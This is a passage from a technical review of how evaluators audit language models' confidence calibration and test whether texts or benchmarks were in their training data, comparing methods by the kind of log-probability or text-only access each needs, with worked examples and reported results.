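| Agreement | Ask the same question K times and count matching answers | Text only | How consistently the model gives that answer |

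For answers of several tokens, evaluators often take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. The word "computation", whose three tokens had probabilities of 0.02, 0.5 and 0.3 in the earlier example, would score 0.14. In a variant called P(True), evaluators show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true, and read the probability of the token "True".

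A model's stated confidence depends on when the model states it. *CALIBER* (2026) separates confidence stated before the model reasons from confidence stated after it answers. The first can reflect only how hard the question looks, while the second can also reflect how the reasoning went. An evaluator should grade the first against the share of attempts that succeed and the second against whether the particular answer is correct.

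According to *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), agreement among sampled replies is more a property of the question than of any one answer, and measuring it takes about ten times as much computing as a single reply. If the answer is one token and the model doesn't reason first, agreement at a temperature of 1 estimates the token probability. With 20 replies and a true value of 0.70, the standard error is 0.10. With a reasoning model, the two quantities differ because agreement covers many reasoning traces and the log-probability covers only one. For free-form answers, the evaluator also has to decide which wordings mean the same thing.

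Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that users rely on stated confidence and on wording such as "I think" or "certainly", because most see only a model's text, while token probabilities matter to developers and to systems that read them, such as a filter that withholds low-probability answers. A model can be well calibrated on one of these signals and poorly calibrated on another. Evaluators need only the model's text to audit the calibration of stated confidence, so this audit is *unaffected* by a lack of log-probability access.

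### The prompt can decide which confidence looks better

Published comparisons of token probability and stated confidence disagree about which is better. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) show that the prompt can determine the result. They tested five open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of questions, for 20 combinations. In each, they kept the model's answer, its stated confidence and the grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they read the answer's token probability.

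One context was the bare question. Another was the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a guess and the probability that it was correct. The averages over the 20 combinations were:

| Confidence | AUROC (higher is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated | 0.702 | 0.433 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.568 | 0.309 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.757 | 0.308 |

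Stated confidence ranked answers much better than token probability in the first context and worse in the second. Token probability's two ECE figures are almost equal but come from opposite errors. Its mean was 0.149 after the bare question, too low in 18 of the 20 combinations, and 0.732 after the original prompt, too high in all 20. Even counting only changes too large to be sampling error, Kim and Kang found eight combinations on each measure in which the better kind of confidence changed with the context.

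Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, removed the average AUROC advantage of stated confidence. A likely reason is that a chat model normally answers a bare question with a full sentence, so it gives any short answer to that question a low probability, whether or not the answer is right. When the models chose a letter from listed options instead, the kind of confidence with the higher AUROC never changed.

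The access a calibration audit needs depends on which prompt precedes the answer when its probability is measured. If it is the original prompt, the auditor needs only the log-probabilities of generated tokens. Measuring a fixed answer's probability after a different prompt requires scoring supplied text, which the leading commercial interfaces don't offer. Kim and Kang recommend using the original prompt for a model that screens its own answers, though they tested no closed models and no models that reason before answering.

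The experiments also exposed a weakness in stated confidence. Models asked to rate an answer gave the correct one only 5.6 percentage points more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question. Swapping one accepted spelling of a correct answer for another raised confidence by 11.4 points on average. When a model had answered wrongly, it was about as confident in its own answer as in the correct one.

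### Stated confidence clusters on a few numbers

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked Qwen3-32B to classify film-review sentences as positive or negative and to state its confidence. Across the whole test set, the model gave eight different confidence values, and it gave 95% in more than half of its replies. They found the same pattern on three other classification tasks and with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

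Such clustering limits what a user can do with the numbers. Suppose a company wants the model to classify only the sentences it is confident about and to leave the rest to people. Rejecting 23.6% of Qwen's classifications left the remaining ones 97.9% accurate. To reach 98%, the company would have to reject 39.7%, because no threshold rejects a share between those two.

Clustering also distorts comparisons between methods. A common score is the area under a curve that plots accuracy against the share of answers rejected. If a method has only a few thresholds, the curve has only a few real points, and joining them with straight lines credits the method with thresholds it doesn't have. A stepwise curve removes that credit. Merdjanovska and colleagues computed the area both ways, averaged over four tasks. Cost is relative to asking for the classification alone.

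| Method | Area, straight lines | Area, steps | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among four replies | 0.808 | 0.683 | 4.0× |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 1.7× |
| Two guesses, each with a stated confidence | 0.757 | 0.731 | 2.3× |
| Mean stated confidence over four replies | 0.741 | 0.734 | 6.8× |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 1.0× |

Agreement falls from first place to last, and plain stated confidence drops below token probability. Agreement falls partly because it was measured over four replies, which allows at most four different values. More replies would give a finer scale. Stated confidence is only narrowly behind token probability, and it still has better AUROC (0.661 against 0.623) and ECE (0.235 against 0.283). Asking for two guesses also puts it ahead on the stepwise curve.

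Log-probabilities can restore the missing detail. When a model writes "95", it also assigns probabilities to other digits in each place. If the first digit is 9 with probability 0.7 and 8 with probability 0.3, and the second is 5 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2, the average is 10 × 8.7 + 4 = 91. This weighting raised the stepwise area from 0.713 to 0.736 without requiring additional replies. Averaging the stated number over four replies raises it almost as much, to 0.734, so an evaluator can get most of the improvement without log-probabilities, but needs four replies instead of one.

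On hard questions, none of these signals works well. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared them on 50 questions from GPQA, a difficult science test, using GPT-4.1 mini. Correctness had a rank correlation of 0.31 with agreement, 0.21 with stated confidence and 0.19 with P(True), the only signal of the three that needs log-probabilities. Stated confidence was still the best signal for deciding which answers to withhold. With only 50 questions, all of these differences could be due to chance.

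### Reasoning models remain overconfident

Stated confidences still cluster at high values when a model reasons first, even though reasoning gives it a chance to notice its mistakes. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten replies to each of many mathematics problems from three open models. Fewer than 5% of the replies stated a confidence below 0.5, and the wrong answers clustered on the same high values as the right ones. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, was right 59% of the time on eight mathematics tests, with an ECE of 0.34, and 45% of the time on eight tests of general knowledge and reasoning, with an ECE of 0.47.

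Developers can train a model to state its confidence more accurately by rewarding it for calibration as well as correctness. One reward is z − (c − z)², where z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. A wrong answer gets −0.81 at a confidence of 0.9 and −0.04 at 0.2. Training Qwen3-8B this way reduced its ECE to 0.14 on mathematics and 0.31 on the general tests. The model still didn't distinguish well between easy and hard material. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on one mathematics test than on another, but its mean confidence was only about 10 points lower.

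Wang and colleagues attribute this to reinforcement learning, which can reward only the numbers that the model outputs. A model that almost never outputs "20%" therefore gets almost no chance to learn when 20% would be right. After they fine-tuned the model on examples that spread confidence evenly from 0 to 1, the same reinforcement learning lowered ECE to 0.09 and 0.18.

Their results include a real case of the constant-confidence problem from the ten-answer example. After a different kind of calibration training, the model had an ECE of only 0.023 on DROP, the reading test, because its confidence was close to its overall accuracy of 83%. An audit that reported only ECE would have passed the model, even though its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.59).

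### Whether a token probability is a belief

Wagner and Abend (2026), in *Express Your Doubts*, argue that evaluators should not treat token probabilities as beliefs about the world in the first place. Their example is a biased coin. Suppose it lands heads 70% of the time, and a model that knows this has to complete a sentence about the next toss. There are three sensible targets for the probability of the token "heads":

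- If the model imitates text, the probability should match how often people write "heads" in such sentences, which depends on their habits as well as on the coin.
- If the model tries to predict the toss correctly, the probability should be 1. Always saying "heads" is right 70% of the time, while saying it 70% of the time is right only 58% of the time.
- If the user wants the chance of heads, the model should write "70%", and the probability of the token "heads" is beside the point.

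Pretraining pushes a model towards the first target. Later training on good answers pushes it towards the second, because it rewards individual answers rather than a distribution over them. On this view, a chat model that gives "heads" a probability of 0.99 may still represent the chance as 70%. Wagner and Abend call it a "category error" to count this difference as a calibration failure. Their argument fits a pattern that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe, in which base models are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and become less so after training to follow instructions, even as their accuracy improves.

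A stated number is also text, shaped by the same training. According to *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a model learns "how people express confidence, not how often they are right". The eight numbers that Qwen3-32B used look more like a habit of expression than eight degrees of belief. Wagner and Abend accept that models often state poorly calibrated probabilities, but argue that better training can fix this, since an accurate report of 70% is the right output for someone who asks for the chance. For the token "heads", however, calibration and accuracy conflict, so better training for accuracy makes calibration worse.

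A second reply is that an auditor doesn't need token probabilities to represent the model's beliefs. A filter that withholds doubtful answers works if low probabilities correlate with mistakes, whatever the probabilities mean. In Kim and Kang's tests, token probabilities read after the right prompt correlated with mistakes better than stated confidence did. This reply is sound for current models, but if training ever pushed every answer's probability close to 1, the probabilities would no longer be calibrated or useful for ranking answers. Agreement between repeated answers has the same problem, because a model that always gives its best guess will give the same answer every time.

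The two sides mostly answer different questions. A high ECE for token probabilities is only weak evidence that a model misjudges its own knowledge, so evaluators testing for that should measure stated confidence. But if a deployed system acts on token probabilities, their calibration matters in its own right.

### Testing one threshold per question

An evaluator who can't read log-probabilities but can set a logit bias can still measure the calibration of token probabilities. Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries*, do it with one request per question. Let p be the probability of "yes" on a yes/no question, counting only those two answers. At a temperature of zero, the model writes whichever is likelier. If the evaluator adds a bias b to the logit of "yes", the model still answers "yes" only if

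log(p / (1 − p)) + b ≥ 0

With b = −2.2, this requires p to be at least about 0.9, because log(0.9 / 0.1) is 2.2. The reply reveals only whether p is above or below that threshold. Plaud and colleagues also add 50 to the logits of both answers to keep the model from writing anything else, which doesn't change the comparison between them.

An audit needs only averages over many questions, so the method splits the questions into groups and tests each group at one threshold, rather than repeating the request at other thresholds to find p for each question. Suppose 40% of the questions in the group tested at 0.8 pass, and 32% of the group both pass and have "yes" as the true answer. In the group tested at 0.9, 25% pass, and 21% both pass and have "yes" as the true answer. By subtraction, about 15% of all questions have a p between 0.8 and 0.9, and about 11% are in that range and have "yes" as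 the true answer. "Yes" is therefore right for 73% of the questions in the range, well below its midpoint of 85%. The range adds 0.15 × 0.85 − 0.11 = 0.0175 to the calibration error.

Plaud and colleagues prove that the total converges to the true calibration error as the number of questions grows, provided that the number of ranges grows slowly enough and accuracy changes smoothly with p. According to their error bounds, halving the estimate's error takes about 32 times as many questions, compared with 8 times for an evaluator who can read the probabilities.

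An evaluator can estimate the Brier score by drawing a threshold t at random between 0 and 1 for each question and testing whether the model's probability of "yes" is above t. If it is above t and the true answer is "no", the question scores 2t. If it is below t and the true answer is "yes", the question scores 2(1 − t). Otherwise the question scores zero. A question's expected score over random thresholds equals its squared error, so the estimate is unbiased at any sample size. The random thresholds add at most 1/3 to the variance per question, which contributes a standard error of at most about 0.018 over 1,000 questions.

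The calibration-error estimate was tested on four open models and two sets of questions, where the ordinary ECE could be computed for comparison. Its typical error ranged from 0.001 to 0.057 across the eight combinations. Using stated confidence instead of the hidden probabilities gave errors from 0.018 to 0.404. The largest was for Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, even though the model's token probabilities had an ECE of only 0.060 there, so stated confidence is not a reliable guide to the calibration of the token probabilities. Most of the threshold replies were simulated from the models' logits, but a check with real logit biases agreed with the simulation in all 4,000 cases.

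The probability a model gives an answer can depend on which letter labels it. When Plaud and colleagues changed whether A or B stood for "true", the probability of the same answer changed by an average of 23 percentage points for Mistral-7B and 4 for Gemma-2-9B. They therefore assigned the letters at random for each question, so that a preference for one letter would average out.

The method works only for questions with two possible answers, and only where the interface accepts a logit bias and lets the evaluator request the most likely token. Some newer commercial models lack at least one of these settings. For a reasoning model, the interface would also need to apply the bias only to the final answer, because adding 50 to the logits of the two answer letters throughout the reply would prevent the model from writing a reasoning trace.

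### What repeated replies can recover

For yes/no questions, an evaluator can estimate the Brier score of the token probabilities from ordinary sampling. If the model gives the right answer a probability of q, the squared error is (1 − q)², which is also the chance that two independent replies are both wrong. The evaluator can send each question twice at a temperature of 1 and report the share of questions with two wrong replies. With 1,000 questions and a true score of 0.225, the standard error is 0.013. The estimate is biased if the provider removes unlikely tokens before sampling.

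ECE requires more replies because an evaluator has to estimate each question's probability before sorting the question into a bin, and noise in those estimates looks like miscalibration. In the same eight combinations, the error was up to 0.37 with one reply per question and at most 0.044 with eight.

Auditing token calibration from text alone is therefore *possible at higher cost* if the answer is a single token and the model writes it immediately, without reasoning first. Otherwise it is *ruled out*. The exact wording of a long answer recurs too rarely for an evaluator to estimate its probability by counting. If the model reasons first, the evaluator would need to see the same reasoning trace many times to estimate the probability of the answer that follows it, and any particular trace is also too rare. Evaluators can still measure how often answers agree in meaning, but that is a different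 quantity.

### Confidence from a stand-in model

Another approach takes the answer from a closed model and the log-probabilities from an open one. Shrivastava, Liang and Kumar (2023) tried this in *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show*, when GPT-4 and Claude returned no probabilities. For each question, they used the probability Llama 2 gave to its own answer as the confidence in GPT-4's answer, even when the two models' answers differed.

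"Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show" scores each method of estimating confidence by the accuracy of the most confident answers, averaged over every possible share of answers kept. Random confidence scores the same as plain accuracy, which was 73.5% for GPT-4 across twelve sets of questions. GPT-4's stated confidence scored 80.5%, Llama 2's probabilities 82.1%, and a mixture of the two 83.4%. Adding agreement among GPT-4's own replies raised the mixture's score to 84.6%. Even probabilities from the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which answered only 47% of the questions correctly, were about as useful as the stronger models' stated confidence.

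Shrivastava and colleagues explain this by noting that questions that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Mixing also helped for the simpler reason that GPT-4 stated a confidence of 0.9 for half of its answers, and Llama's probabilities broke the ties. Giving Llama's probability a weight of only 0.1% was enough to help.

Later researchers have applied the idea to newer models and to actions as well as answers. *Trust in One Round* (2026) estimates confidence in GPT-4o's answers from the internal activity of a small text-reading model. The estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones on several fact-checking tests, but the paper does not compare them with estimates from GPT-4o's own internal activity. *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao and Pandey, 2026) gives an open model everything an agent has seen, along with the agent's proposed action, and scores the action from the open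 model's log-probabilities. In the 2023 method, the stand-in did not see the answer being scored. On difficult coding tasks, the open model's score had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.598 for the agent's stated confidence.

Zhao and Pandey also showed the score to the agent after each step, which raised its success rate by 12 and 14 percentage points on benchmarks where it acted in a live environment. Some of that gain may come from prompting the agent to think again. On tasks where mistakes produce no error message, the agent did 8 points better with real scores than with random ones.

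A stand-in's numbers can help a user catch mistakes, but an evaluator can't tell from them whether the closed model's own probabilities are calibrated, because the method doesn't use those probabilities. The numbers are least reliable when the closed model makes mistakes that the stand-in would not. If a question is easy for the stand-in but the closed model gets it wrong, perhaps because of a fault in its training, the borrowed confidence will be high. With this method, auditing the closed model's calibration is therefore *possible only with a weaker test*. An evaluator can look for such mistakes by grading a sample of answers with high borrowed confidence, and should repeat the check whenever the closed model changes.

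## Testing whether a text was in the training data

High accuracy and good calibration mean less if a model saw the test questions during training, because leaked questions inflate the results of capability tests. They can also distort propensity tests, because a model may respond differently to a scenario it has read about than to a new one. Developers try to filter benchmarks out of their training data, but outsiders have to trust that the filters worked. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) notes that these filters can have bugs or cover only some benchmarks.

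Auditors also ask whether a model was trained on private medical records, copyrighted books, or hazardous papers that its developer promised to exclude. Researchers call a test for this *membership inference*. Texts in the training data are members, and all others are non-members.

### Three scores for one sentence

Most membership tests rely on the fact that training on a text raises the probability the model gives it. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model trained on a local-history page that contains the sentence "The bridge opened in March 1931". The auditor scores the sentence with the model under test and with a reference model that never saw the page. If each word is one token, the values after "The" might be:

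| Token | Probability, tested model | Log-probability | Probability, reference model | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bridge | 0.02 | −3.91 | 0.02 | −3.91 |
| opened | 0.10 | −2.30 | 0.08 | −2.53 |
| in | 0.60 | −0.51 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| March | 0.15 | −1.90 | 0.10 | −2.30 |
| 1931 | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.005 | −5.30 |

The simplest score is the *average log-likelihood*, the mean of the log-probabilities. For the tested model it is −11.62 / 5 = −2.32. A higher score suggests that the text was in the training data, but predictable sentences score high whether or not the model trained on them.

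*Comparison with a reference model* corrects for how predictable a sentence is. The reference model's average is −2.91, so the tested model scores 0.59 higher. A predictable sentence would score high with both models, and the difference would be small.

*Min-K%* averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely K% of tokens. The assumption is that an unseen text usually contains a few words to which the model gives very low probability, and that training on the text raises those probabilities. With K at 40, the score is the average of the two lowest values, for "bridge" and "1931", which is −3.45. The reference model scores −4.61 by the same rule. The gap between the models is 1.15, twice as large as before, because most of the evidence is in the date. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a K of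 20, a common choice.

To decide from a score whether a text was in the training data, the auditor needs a threshold, usually set using texts known to be outside it. Researchers report how well a score separates members (texts in the training data) from non-members as an AUC, which is the same measure as the AUROC in the calibration tests, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also report the share of members a test catches when it wrongly flags 1% of non-members, which matters more for an accusation about one document.

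All three scores require an interface that returns log-probabilities for supplied text, not just for generated tokens. Some tests of which model a provider is serving require this too. The workaround that uses prefill and top-k log-probabilities works poorly for Min-K%, because the score depends on the least likely tokens, which are most often missing from a top-20 list. He et al. also consider top-k values insufficient for the existing tests.

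### The order of a benchmark's questions

Oren and colleagues designed a test for leaked benchmarks that needs no reference model and no texts known to be absent from the training data. It compares the probability a model gives to the questions in their published order with the probability it gives to shuffled orders. If the published order is random, a model that was not trained on the file is no more likely to give the highest probability to that order than to any other. A model that was trained on the file may give the published order a higher probability.

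In the basic version, the auditor joins the questions into one long text and scores it in the published order, then in many shuffled orders. The p-value is

p = (number of shuffles that score higher + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

If the model assigns the published order a higher log-probability than all 99 shuffles, p is 0.01. For an uncontaminated model, the published order is equally likely to take any rank from first to hundredth, so the test wrongly indicates contamination at this level 1% of the time. This holds even if the model assigns higher probability to certain kinds of order, such as those with similar questions side by side, because the published order is no more likely than a shuffle to be of that kind. The false-positive rate therefore depends only on the shuffling, whereas the false-positive rate of a Min-K% threshold depends on how well the non-members used to set it were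 chosen.

The basic version needs a huge number of shuffles to produce very small p-values. Oren and colleagues therefore split the benchmark into blocks of consecutive questions and shuffle within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from that of the published order. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference is above zero. If 50 blocks have an average difference of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 2, the t-statistic is 0.8 / (2 / √50) = 2.8, and p is about 0.003. The guarantee is approximate in this version, but close with enough blocks.

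To try the test, the researchers trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text and ten small benchmarks. They had shuffled the benchmarks and included each between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times and none of the three that appeared once. For one benchmark with ten copies, the block version gave a p-value of 2 × 10⁻¹¹, compared with 0.009 for the basic version. In another experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

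Oren and colleagues then tested five public models on eight benchmarks and found little evidence of contamination. The clearest result was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral-7B on a set of science questions, which is borderline when so many tests are run. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) applied the method to multilingual benchmarks and found stronger evidence of contamination. Instruction-tuned versions of Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral, each with about 7 billion parameters, had p-values below 0.001 on several of these benchmarks.

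These findings depend on the assumption that the published order is random. Numbered questions or neighbouring duplicates violate it, and Oren and colleagues suspected that at least 14 of MMLU's subject tests had a non-random order. They ran the same statistical tests on BioMedLM, a model trained only on biomedical papers, to find benchmarks that would produce false positives. They also ask benchmark authors to shuffle their questions before publishing. Even then, the test detects only copies that keep the published order, so it would miss a model trained on the questions' source articles or on the questions one at a time.

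The block version takes about 2,600 requests for a 1,000-question benchmark, and each request must return log-probabilities for text the auditor supplies. Auditors who can see only a model's text output have instead asked it to complete test questions and checked whether the completions match the originals. Oren and colleagues note that this method offers no comparable control of false positives and works only when memorisation is strong enough to appear in the output.

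A text-only auditor could keep the guarantee by showing the model one question and asking which of two others follows it in the published file. A model that never saw the file would be right about half the time, so a score above 52.6% on 1,000 choices would be significant at the 5% level. However, the model would have to recall the order on request, which probably requires much stronger memorisation than a small shift in probability does. Contamination testing from text alone is therefore *possible only with a weaker test*.

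### Estimating likelihood from generated words

For other documents, text-only methods try to estimate the likelihood scores from the model's output. PETAL, by He and colleagues, gives the model the first part of a text, has it generate the next token, and measures how close in meaning that token is to the real one. It repeats this at every later position, each time giving the model the real text up to that point. If the real text is "We all love", a model that generates "like" after "We all" has probably given "love" a higher probability than one that generates "hate".

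To convert similarity into probability, PETAL needs a stand-in model whose log-probabilities the auditor can read. He et al. used GPT-2 XL, an open model from 2019. They ran the same text through it, fitted a straight line relating similarity to log-probability, and used that line to estimate log-probabilities from the tested model's similarities. The average of these estimates approximates the text's average log-likelihood under the tested model.

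This assumes that similarity relates to probability in roughly the same way in both models, but the stand-in does not have to have been trained on the text. The assumption held fairly well. The slope of the line was between 3.47 and 3.83 for four quite different models, and switching the stand-in changed the AUC by less than 0.06. One reason the AUC changed so little is that, if every text had the same line, the ranking of texts would depend only on their average similarity, not on the stand-in.

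On WikiMIA, a set of Wikipedia passages, PETAL nearly matched the AUC of the log-probability methods it approximates. With Pythia-6.9B, an open model, it scored 0.64, compared with 0.64 for average log-likelihood and 0.66 for Min-K%. At a 1% false-positive rate, PETAL identified 4.9% of the training texts, average log-likelihood 6.2% and Min-K% 8.8%. PETAL did worse on arXiv papers, with an AUC of 0.58 against 0.66 for average log-likelihood, perhaps because GPT-2 XL handles their mathematical markup badly.

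In *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation*, Niu, Ge and Huang (2026) estimate the probability of each word in a text without using a stand-in language model. They sample several next words at each position and count each sample as 1 if it matches the real word exactly, or as a fraction if it has a similar meaning. The average over the samples is the estimate.

They make these estimates three times for each text: once on its own, once after seven texts known to be members, and once after seven known non-members. The final score is

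(average after non-members − average after members) / average on its own

where each average is an estimated log-likelihood. Niu and colleagues expect unfamiliar context to lower the likelihood of members more than that of non-members. Since all the averages are negative, a larger drop gives a higher score.

The extra texts account for most of the method's success. On Pythia-6.9B, they raised the AUC to about 0.85, from between 0.55 and 0.62 depending on passage length. But the auditor has to know which of the extra texts are members of the training data. Mislabelling two of the 14 lowered the AUC to 0.80 in one test, and mislabelling six lowered it to 0.49. Artificial texts written to resemble members and non-members gave an AUC of 0.75.

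Zhu and Yang (2026), in *Have You Ever Seen Them?*, test whether a model has learned about a person or organisation from any text in its training data. They give the model a name and about 20 related names, dates or places from a Wikipedia page, and ask who the person is. They then repeat the question with the clues in a different order, with some clues missing, or at another temperature. If the model has learned about the person, its answers should agree. A small classifier, trained on people known to be in or out of the training data, uses the similarity of the answers to predict whether the person was in it.

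The method had an AUC of up to 0.97 for people on OpenLLaMA-7B, compared with 0.80 for PETAL on texts about the same people. For organisations, the best AUC was 0.89. These figures probably overstate what the method can do, because Zhu and Yang invented the non-members by joining halves of two names and adding clues from unrelated pages. The larger Qwen2.5-72B often output comments that the clues looked like a random assortment. A model can detect that without training on any text about the person, so the method has not yet been shown to work for real but obscure people whose clues fit together.

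| Method | Requests | Stand-in language model | What else the auditor needs | Results on larger or commercial models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PETAL (He and colleagues) | 1 per token | Yes, to convert similarity into probability | A threshold | AUC 0.67 on GPT-3.5 and 0.61 on Gemini 1.5 Flash, catching 4.2% and 2.5% of members at 1% false positives |
| Word-level estimation (Niu and colleagues) | About 990 per short passage | None | Seven members and seven non-members | AUC 0.91 on GPT-5-Chat, 0.78 on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.66 on Claude Haiku 4.5, catching 67%, 37% and 22% of members at 5% false positives |
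| Entity questioning (Zhu and Yang) | At most 25 per person or organisation | None | A classifier trained on known members and non-members | AUC 0.94 on Qwen2.5-72B, catching 50% of members at 1% false positives |

The word-level method is affordable for short passages. Testing 240 of them took about 237,000 requests per model and cost $267 for GPT-5-Chat, $241 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and $78 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The accuracy figures for commercial models are open to doubt because of how researchers usually choose the passages.

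Text-only tests work much better for examples in a model's prompt than for training documents. *Membership Inference Attacks Against In-Context Learning* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that infer which examples a hidden prompt contains. In some tests on LLaMA, their accuracy advantage over guessing was more than 95%. The prompt examples are part of the model's input when it answers, whereas a training document is one of billions.

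### When members and non-members come from the same period

WikiMIA takes its members from before 2017 and its non-members from after 2023. The commercial-model results in the table for PETAL and the word-level method use updated versions of WikiMIA. A test can therefore do well by telling old articles from new ones, without detecting whether the model trained on either. He and colleagues know of this objection and reply that telling members from later texts is useful in practice. But an auditor rarely needs help with texts written after training ended, because the disputed cases are documents the developer could have used.

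Several researchers found this problem in 2024. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) explains that a classifier can separate members from non-members in such datasets by guessing each text's date, without querying the model. *SoK* (2024) examined six datasets with a classifier that only counts words, and found strong differences between members and non-members in all six. In *LLM Dataset Inference* (2024), Min-K% distinguished texts from different time periods, but its AUC ranged from 0.4 to 0.7 when members and non-members were random samples of the same collection.

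The word-level method may be especially vulnerable because the seven old or seven recent articles placed before a passage also show the model what text from each period looks like. On MIMIR, which draws both groups from the same collections, its average AUC for Pythia-6.9B was 0.73, slightly below the 0.74 of plain average log-likelihood. Its AUC ranged from 0.95 on mathematics problems to 0.56 on posts from a technology forum.

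Researchers have since built fairer tests using models with public training data. *CheckMIABench* (2026) takes a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training, and uses the texts the model had already seen as members and later training texts as non-members. Because the developers shuffled the training data, both groups have the same distribution. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched members and non-members of the OLMo 2 training data by vocabulary and, where possible, by date and quality. A word-counting classifier then had an average AUC of 0.50, which is chance level, as intended.

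Shi and colleagues tested 18 methods on four sizes of OLMo 2. The best method had an average AUC of 0.68. On data from the main pretraining stage, Min-K% scored 0.57 and average log-likelihood scored 0.56. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other text. When they deliberately mismatched the texts that were in the training data and those that weren't, AUCs moved by up to 0.42.

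*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) offers two explanations for the attacks' weak results. Training on a text once among trillions of words may leave little trace, and texts inside and outside the training data may overlap so much that the distinction becomes fuzzy. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that a paraphrase in the training data can preserve sensitive information without matching the original text. For hazardous material, testing what the model knows is therefore often more informative than testing whether it was trained on a particular file.

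The strongest evidence about the first explanation comes from an experiment in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026). The experiment used 7,814 pairs of documents matched by subject, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair went into the last stage of training for OLMo 2 1B. The model from the developer's own run of that stage, which used the same data without these documents, served as an almost perfect reference model.

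Training on a document once raised its average log-probability by 0.022 per token, or about 2% in probability, beyond any change in the matched document. This effect is too small to identify most training documents. Tests without a reference model had AUCs within 0.07 of 0.5, the value expected by chance. With the perfect reference model, the AUC was 0.767, but comparing the two models' likelihoods identified only 3.8% of training documents at a 1% false-positive rate. At that threshold, if one document in 100 were in the training data, only about 4% of the flagged documents would be training documents.

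Adjusting for how unpredictable each token was and setting a separate threshold for each type of document raised the detection rate to 31%. An outside auditor would not have this reference model, though, and a less closely matched comparison can mislead. For example, arXiv papers that were in neither training run gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, more than the gain from training on a paper once, because the model had trained on similar papers.

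The same experiment produced the best recent results in favour of membership tests. The effect is small but consistent, so it becomes clear over a collection. With the perfect reference, 13 matched pairs were enough for an 80% chance of detecting training on the collection, at a 5% false-positive rate. The number rose to 14 with a reference trained on the same data in a different order, and to 87 with the public checkpoint from before the last training stage.

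The effect also grew with repetition. For arXiv papers that appeared up to 32 times, it grew almost in proportion to the number of copies. At a 1% false positive rate, the test caught most individual papers in the training data once they had appeared somewhere between four and eight times, close to the four copies at which Oren and colleagues began to detect benchmarks reliably. After the model was trained to follow instructions, 89% of the average effect remained, so the evidence can survive in a finished assistant. These results are for one small model and documents added late in training, and they may not apply to much larger models or to text added earlier.

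So the best tests depend on reference models that closely match the tested model, and these are expensive to train. According to *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026), a leading method typically trains dozens of matched models with and without the text, which is impractical for large language models. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) found that accuracy keeps improving with more reference models, and treats about 16 as a small number. An outsider can't train even one for a closed model. A provider could help by scoring texts with an earlier checkpoint as well as the released model.

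An auditor with text-only access loses little when testing for a single document that the model read once, because even the best tests with log-probabilities identify few such documents. The verdict is close to *ruled out* with or without log-probabilities. The auditor loses more when testing for collections or repeated documents. At 100 draws per token, estimating the likelihood of 13 pairs of 1,000-token documents would take 2.6 million short generations. Tokens with a probability well below 1% would often never appear, so their log-probabilities would remain unknown. A text-only auditor can use PETAL or the word-level method on such a collection, so the verdict is *possible only with a weaker test*. Neither method has been shown to detect an effect as small as 0.022 per token.

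### How often a model reproduces a passage

A model can train on a document without being able to reproduce it. In a privacy or copyright dispute, an auditor may need to know how easily someone could extract the text. The usual test is to give the model the start of a passage and check whether it writes the rest word for word.

With an interface that scores supplied text, the auditor can calculate the probability of extraction exactly, from one request that contains the opening and the real continuation. Without log-probabilities, the auditor has to generate continuations until one matches. For a 50-token continuation, the difference in effort grows quickly as memorisation weakens:

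| Typical probability of each real token | Probability of the whole continuation | Replies needed for a 95% chance of one exact match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.36 | 7 |
| 0.95 | 0.077 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 0.0052 | 580 |
| 0.80 | 0.000014 | 210,000 |
| 0.50 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |

Prompting the model once at temperature zero takes less compute than repeated sampling, but it can overstate or understate how likely the model is to reproduce a passage under ordinary sampling. If every token in a 50-token passage has a probability of 0.8, the model reproduces the passage at temperature zero, although ordinary sampling would almost never do so. If 49 of the tokens have a probability of 0.98 and the other has a probability of 0.4 against an alternative token at 0.6, the model never produces the passage at temperature zero, but ordinary sampling produces it about 15% of the time.

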